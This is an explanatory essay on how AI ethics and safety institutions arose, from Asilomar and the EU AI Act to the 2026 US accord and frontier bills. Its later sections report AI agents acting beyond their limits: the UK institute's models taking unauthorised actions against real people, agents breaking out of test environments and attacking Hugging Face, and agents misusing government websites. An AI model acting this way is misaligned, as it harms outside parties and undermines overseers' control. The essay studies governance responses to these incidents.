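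The Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the proposal, though it changed what the law covered.

### The principles and how to count them

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The 2017 attendees produced 23 voluntary principles, many of which Blue and Hogan find vague. The principle on personal data, for instance, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

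By 1975, biologists had already paused their experiments and had to agree on precautions before they could resume. The Future of Life Institute published its AI principles in 2017 but did not ask for a pause until March 2023, when it proposed six months. AI companies had given up nothing in 2017, so they had no similar reason to agree on anything precise.

The European Commission's 52-member expert group started work in June 2018 and published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and largely blamed industry. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted principles drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. UNESCO's 193 member states approved a longer recommendation in November 2021, opposing the use of AI for mass surveillance or for social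 scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour). None of these documents is legally binding.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched until 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, and found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. No database of such documents existed, so they started with four web pages that collected links, which yielded 27 eligible documents, and found others through web searches.

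Of the documents reviewed in "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines", 88 percent appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from Britain, while no African or South American country had produced one of its own. The search probably missed documents in languages other than English.

The figure of 84 counts documents, not organisations with a code of conduct. It includes three reports by one research institute, two documents each from IBM, Microsoft and Intel, and a position paper by Green politicians in the European Parliament. Some of these give advice to others and don't commit the issuer to anything.

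| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The documents also differed on whether responsibility lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Jobin and colleagues noted conflicting requirements too. A company may need more personal data to make a system less biased, but privacy requires giving people more control over that data.

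### Company ethics boards

Most company ethics boards can't stop a project, so they are more like advisory commissions than review boards. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced one of the first joint bodies, the Partnership on AI, in September 2016. It brought in charities and academics to work on good practice. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved.

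Google announced an external advisory council of eight people on 26 March 2019. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Google's employees had more influence than its council. In 2018 thousands of them protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 without needing approval from any outside body.

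An ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted longer and gave a clearer test of a board's influence. In 2022 most of its members voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. After a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway, for use in schools. Nine members resigned, which embarrassed Axon into pausing a project that the board's vote had not stopped. But members who resign lose their say in the company's later decisions.

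### Reviewing AI projects before they start

Every university with federal research money already had a review board, but these boards exist to protect study participants. Under American rules, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A researcher who trains a face-recognition program on published photographs may have no research subjects in the legal sense, even if a government later uses the program to track its critics. Jobin and colleagues expected most AI work by companies and governments to remain outside these boards' oversight.

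A university board may also have nothing to review when a company runs the experiment. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether cheerful or gloomy posts affected their mood. Cornell University's board decided it did not need to review the work of Cornell staff on the experiment, because they had only seen the results. The public learned of the experiment in June 2014, and by October Facebook had promised to review sensitive research internally.

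In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. This affected companies too, because their researchers also want to publish there. But authors wrote their statements after finishing the research, so the requirement did not amount to a review board. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

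Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, reviews projects before they receive funding. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the process. The Public Health Service set a similar condition on its grants in 1966, but it had a government's budget.

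Oxford chose to adapt its existing committees. Its central research ethics committee began reviewing its procedures in 2023 because more and more projects used or developed AI. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop that the committee held for researchers and committee members in March 2024. The participants generally thought that the existing principles and committees were a good basis. Their main worry was speed, because the best AI technique for a study can change between the committee's approval and the start of work. They suggested periodic reviews and a panel of specialists whom committees could consult quickly.

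Some participants feared that committees would be too strict with anything that mentioned AI, and wanted scrutiny to depend on the risk. The workshop is good evidence of what people at one university found difficult, but weaker evidence that existing committees are adequate, since many participants sat on the committees or had an interest in quick approval.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *AI Act* describes the legislation as the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere, though European data protection law had restricted decisions made entirely by computer since 1995.

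The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, so several of the red lines that the expert group had dropped became law. Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. "High-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets credit, are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act places few or no requirements on most other AI software.

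This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, so it suits exam-marking software better than a chatbot that can mark exams, write code and give medical advice. European governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems in 2021, but once ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers could no longer leave them out. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of the most powerful ones. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release.

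Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They needed technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

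In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date | Time from the proposal |
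|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Most other rules | August 2026 | unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent | none | December 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

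The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: the standards and the national enforcement authorities were both late. There was also political pressure to make Europe more competitive. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council's announcement of the law, presents it as part of a campaign against red tape, which European leaders had called for in 2024.

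The delay will be longer for some systems than the table shows. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have another sixteen months to launch hiring software that may never have to meet the requirements.

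Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments are largely cosmetic and only buy time. Either way, the law needed amending before its main part had taken effect, as Victoria's IVF law did in the 1980s. In Victoria, scientists wanted to do something the law prohibited, while in Europe, officials had not finished the instructions for complying.

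The same amending law also contains the Act's fastest rule. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not mentioned such images, but legislators could add a ban because a bill was already before them. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Kingdon's account of policy windows and the history of the American drug law of 1962 would both lead us to expect this.

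| Institution | Kind | Date | Time from AlexNet | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | advisory body | September 2016 | 4 years | no single event |
| Asilomar AI principles | guideline | January 2017 | 4 years 3 months | no single event |
| Google's AI principles | guideline | June 2018 | 5 years 8 months | employees' protest, two months earlier |
| EU expert group | advisory commission | June 2018 | 5 years 8 months | no single event |
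| Stanford's review | review board | 2020 | about 8 years | no single event |
| EU AI Act in force | binding rule | August 2024 | 11 years 10 months | no single event |
| Ban on sexual images without consent | binding rule | December 2026 | 14 years 2 months | Grok's images, 11 months earlier |

Trigger delays were short in the two cases with a clear trigger. The other institutions grew out of several years of general concern, so their trigger delays would depend mainly on which news story counted as the trigger.

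### Whether principles can do for AI what they did for medicine

Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the AI guidelines will achieve less than the medical principles, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that builds software for insurers owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the people the insurers assess are not its customers.

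AI developers also have no long professional history. Medicine has had centuries to work out, through failure and revision, what a good doctor does in particular situations. AI developers come from many fields and build products for every industry, so a principle that covers them all has to be very abstract. Words such as "fairness" then hide disagreements, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

Third, medicine has tested ways to put principles into daily practice, through ethics committees, hospital policies and decisions in earlier cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where there is less pressure to cut costs. Finally, a doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice. A programmer needs no licence, and the main computing associations can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working.

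*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes this further and asks on whom anyone could impose AI standards without a defined profession. The AI Act places its obligations on the companies that supply and use the systems. Mittelstadt had similarly recommended that AI ethics examine businesses and their aims as well as the conduct of individual employees. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, beginning with cases such as face recognition for the police.

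"Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI" (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI lacks four things medicine has: a shared aim, professional norms, proven ways to put principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. The paper compares a young field with present-day medicine, which has had decades to build institutions. American medicine in the 1960s also had principles, but little that made doctors follow them. The best-known principles, those of the *Belmont Report*, were written for research, which also lacks a shared aim. The scientist wants knowledge, and the subject may get no benefit at all. Those principles had an effect because review boards applied them and the government could withhold grants. This suggests that accountability matters most of the four, and it is also the one that a legislature can supply.

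Mittelstadt wrote that if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users, the principles-based approach could count as a success. The AI Act partly meets that condition. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) describes the expert group's guidelines as the ethical framework for the Commission's proposal for the Act, made two years later. But the Act resembles product safety law more than medical ethics, because it requires a company to test and document its hiring software but not to put applicants' interests before its own.

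Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, accepted in 2022 that principles are a poor starting point for writing design rules, but argued that their main value lies in influencing the culture in which developers work. Medical students now routinely learn the principles of bioethics, which supports her view, but the medical profession can also enforce its standards by barring people from practice.

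*AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* instead questions what AI ethics copied from bioethics. Most guidelines assume that developers apply general principles to individual cases, a view of moral reasoning that bioethicists themselves have criticised as too simple. The paper recommends borrowing from safety research and impact assessment, which look at how whole organisations produce good or bad results. This fits with most of Mittelstadt's argument, since he also asked for detailed case studies and treated ethics as a process.

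### Proposals to copy bioethics directly

In *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2023), M. Anthony Mills called for an American council on AI modelled on the President's Council on Bioethics, created in 2001. Writing a few weeks after President Biden issued a long executive order on AI, Mills thought officials were asking only how to make AI safe and fair, and that nobody in government was asking what it should be for. His council would include philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers, and would publish its disagreements. In 2002 the bioethics council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split ten to seven against allowing cloning for research, and its report let members explain their own positions.

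Mills admitted that such a council would seem too weak to people who want regulation. A more practical problem is that a president could easily ignore or close an AI council with the same legal basis as the bioethics council. President Bush decided his stem cell policy without waiting for that council, and President Obama dissolved it.

A later proposal would give ethics bodies more power. In February 2026, people from industry, government and universities met at New York University for a summit on governing frontier AI. *AI Ethics 2.0* (Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, 2026) applies the summit's approach to hospitals. Hospitals are starting to use AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, and one company's voice agents have already handled more than 115 million patient interactions.

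The central proposal is a standing body in each hospital system with the authority to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI system. Most hospital ethics committees can only advise. The body would also keep checking systems after approving them, because an update can change how an agent behaves, and staff could report failures without being punished. Without such checks, American gene therapy reviewers in the 1990s approved trials but rarely heard about the side effects.

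Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want hospitals to act without waiting for legislation. They report that 43 percent of surveyed health systems were piloting AI agents, but only 3 percent had put them into live clinical use. Only 18 percent had an organisation-wide AI governance strategy. The average time that health systems took to buy an AI product had fallen from 8 months to 6.6, leaving less time to review it.

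## AI safety and alignment institutions

Hospitals are trying to review AI agents they have already bought, but the founders of the first alignment institutions had nothing to review because they were worried about machines nobody knew how to build.

### Warnings and research before the technology existed

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Science* about machines that learn. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned draughts well enough to beat him. Wiener thought people might not understand such machines quickly enough to correct them, and so had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

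Samuel published a refutation four months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. But a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm if the programmer forgot to mention something. Much alignment research starts from this gap between what people ask for and what they want.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

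Nobody founded an institution in response for 35 years. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They meant to build advanced AI as soon as possible, and only later made safety their main concern. The first alignment institute therefore began working on alignment a few years after it was founded, just as some American bioethics commissions existed on paper before they met.

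The next institutions opened at universities. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and studied many threats to human survival. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later published Muehlhauser's study of how bioethics grew. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024. According to the institute, the Oxford faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020. The Hastings Center had avoided this risk by staying outside any university.

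AI companies also hired safety researchers. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the AI practises until that program rates it highly. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Safety research thus helped create the product that drew governments' attention to AI, so institutions did not simply follow the technology.

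None of these research bodies could stop anyone from building or releasing a model. Safety teams inside companies were closer to the decisions but depended on their employers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team ten months later, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

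AI safety research bodies trained people before governments needed them, as the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute had done in bioethics. In 2024 the US government appointed Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", as head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became research director of the UK AI Safety Institute.

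### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

Some institutions aim to change what developers do, and nearly all of them formed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House they would test models before releasing them.

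Anthropic published the first detailed safety framework on 19 September 2023, less than ten months after ChatGPT came out. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, which closely resemble the P1 to P4 scale in NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needs level 3 protections, which include stronger defences against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. NIH had been similarly cautious in 1976 about DNA whose hazards nobody had measured.

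AI companies' safety frameworks differ from NIH's containment rules mainly in who decides. NIH wrote its rules for laboratories that wanted its money, while an AI company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the framework. The company may hold back a model that does badly, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but its framework gives outsiders no power to force it to do so.

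OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish theirs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation that centres on these frameworks.

### Government institutes and international summits

Britain founded the first government institute for AI safety in November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It grew out of a task force that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that spring with £100 million in funding. A week before launching the institute, Sunak said in a speech that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in extreme cases people might lose control of it completely. He also objected that only the companies making AI were testing it for safety, and said they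 shouldn't judge their own work.

The institute can examine a model before release if the company agrees, but it started with no legal power to demand access or block a release. That makes it closest to an advisory commission, though it also runs its own experiments, which carry risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two models the institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

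The United States announced an AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch. President Biden had just signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. CAISI has no statute of its own, so it is nearly as exposed to a change of president as the bioethics commissions were.

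Sunak launched the British institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks. Later summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and CSIS finds that the meetings moved away from safety towards national sovereignty, investment and adoption.

A more lasting result was a scientific report that the Bletchley governments commissioned from a group led by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and set out the evidence on AI risks without recommending policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel of 40 members, which, like Bengio's group, has no power over AI developers.

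### California and New York

California enacted the first American law on frontier models after an earlier attempt failed. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess their models' risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits before releasing a model. It would also have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, even if people used them only for harmless tasks.

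Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) adds that the law strengthens protection for whistleblowers and that the state attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law does not require audits, create a new board or ban dangerous releases.

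Like the Public Health Service's 1966 rule, SB 53 leaves the standards largely to the institutions it regulates. Critics of early AI ethics codes feared that voluntary promises would delay binding rules. California legislators turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty within about two years, but companies still choose most of what they promise. A stronger bill failed before SB 53 passed, which gives the critics' concern some support.

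New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had also enacted a frontier law by October 2026.

No catastrophe preceded any of these laws. The EU imposed binding duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models before the states did, through AI Act provisions that had applied since August 2025.

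### China in November 2026

China was quicker than either. Its rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. But the rules dealt mostly with the content chatbots produce for the public, including on politics, and had little to do with keeping advanced models under control.

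On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, and China had not yet passed the legislation.

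### The United States from April to August 2026

The US government changed its approach to AI safety within a few months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Until then, he writes, Trump's officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. In May the government made new agreements with AI companies to test models before release.

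Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May but cancelled the signing, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains its two main parts. Officials were to develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking capabilities and use it to decide which models needed attention. Developers could then choose to give the government and trusted partners access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

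The order specified that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had pushed for that wording and for the shorter period, while others in the discussions wanted to make the arrangement compulsory. The order's stated reason was that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations".

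In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During testing, AI agents had worked around their restrictions and entered the company's systems. Anthropic and then Meta soon disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. The causes differed, and in some of the Anthropic and Meta cases someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

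More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also issued a warning that month, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, whereas Peter Buxtun had objected to the Tuskegee study on his own. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the employees' statement.

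The White House presented its voluntary framework to the main companies on 4 August. Officials had worked on it since June, so the July disclosures can't have prompted it, though they may have affected its contents. A company can submit a model for up to 30 days, during which its own staff might have limited access to it. As far as Nolan's sources could tell, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these models, which include the strongest Chinese ones.

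The public can't check any of this because the administration decided not to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the framework a licensing regime in practice, made in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more regulation, objected that a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. NIH, by contrast, had discussed its draft DNA guidelines in public.

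### The September accord and the task force

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The company's review found that the agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but found no access to accounts or private data. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) adds that Transluce, a research group, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a simple hack of an Education Department website and failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen.

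Four days later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

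- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor to check them again
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Three of them had recently disclosed such incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of 25 September probably didn't prompt the commitment, because six companies would need more than four days to agree on a text. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

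On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no authority from Congress. Microsoft and Amazon had attended the signing of the accord but declined to sign. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, does have legal power because he also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests models, over agents that escaped their test environments. As with heart transplants, an existing authority could act while Congress was still deciding whether to create a new one.

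The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and began work on a system for companies to report break-ins and other problems. Its leaders cited incidents as a reason for concern and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" by companies. But the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

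Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one that can fine and expel its members, but a government agency supervises it under a statute. Without a statute, an AI version would have less power to penalise its members.

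The accord had set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't give auditors the power to stop a project, as a review board can.

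Alignment institutions can look early or late, depending on whether we count from ChatGPT or from the Hugging Face disclosure:

| Institution | Kind | Date | Time from ChatGPT | Time from the July 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | research body | 2000 | 22 years before | 26 years before |
| Anthropic's safety framework | guideline | September 2023 | almost 10 months | 2 years 10 months before |
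| UK institute | testing and advice | November 2023 | 11 months | 2 years 8 months before |
| California law in force | binding rule | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | 6 months before |
| US framework for reviewing models | guideline | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months | weeks after |
| White House accord | guideline | September 2026 | 3 years 10 months | 2 months after |
| US federal statute | binding rule | none by December 2026 | no end | no end |

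ChatGPT's release is the better date to count from for rules on the misuse of powerful models. For rules on keeping models under control, the July disclosure is a better fit, because it gave the public a clear case of agents doing serious harm that their makers hadn't intended. That harm fell far short of the permanent loss of control that Good had in mind. If we count from a loss of that kind, everything in the table is early.

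### Three bills in Congress

On 4 June, before the July incidents, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed clause would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. One former congressman called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good unless Congress changed that clause.

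The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a risk-based national framework. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then wanted to add rules on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) connects his request to the Hugging Face attack. The incidents therefore changed an existing proposal, as Kingdon would expect. In September senators were negotiating their own draft, which would have let the government block unsafe models but overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

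By early December there were three main bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
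| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | independent organisations | government evaluators inside companies | independent organisations |
| Safety standards | no binding federal ones | government sets them | approval process |
| Power to block a model | government can block dangerous models | commerce secretary can block a release | no release without approval |
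| Start | July version: 180 days to write the main rules | emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | no date in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues |

MONITOR most resembles Britain's IVF law, which bars anyone from treating a patient without a licence. FRONTIER instead relies on qualified outsiders to judge each developer, and sets few standards for them to apply.

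The July version of FRONTIER shows how an emergency power might work. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by evading its developer's control. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. If it found that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it. These limits protect companies from arbitrary bans, but they also make the power depend on someone recognising the danger in time.

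SAFE AI would give CAISI wider powers. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors, as Good described in 1965.

The sponsors of SAFE AI did cite the incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments, and Don Beyer mentioned both recent incidents and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, argued more generally that companies should have to show they had done the necessary work. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford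 to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had also mentioned rogue agents, but he gave Congress's failure to regulate social media as another reason to act.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest bill, but they see the 18-month wait before most of its rules apply as its biggest problem. If computing power for training doubles every six months, as Kim assumed, developers would be using eight times as much by the end of the wait. The regulator needs that time to hire evaluators and write standards. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 partly because the standards weren't ready.

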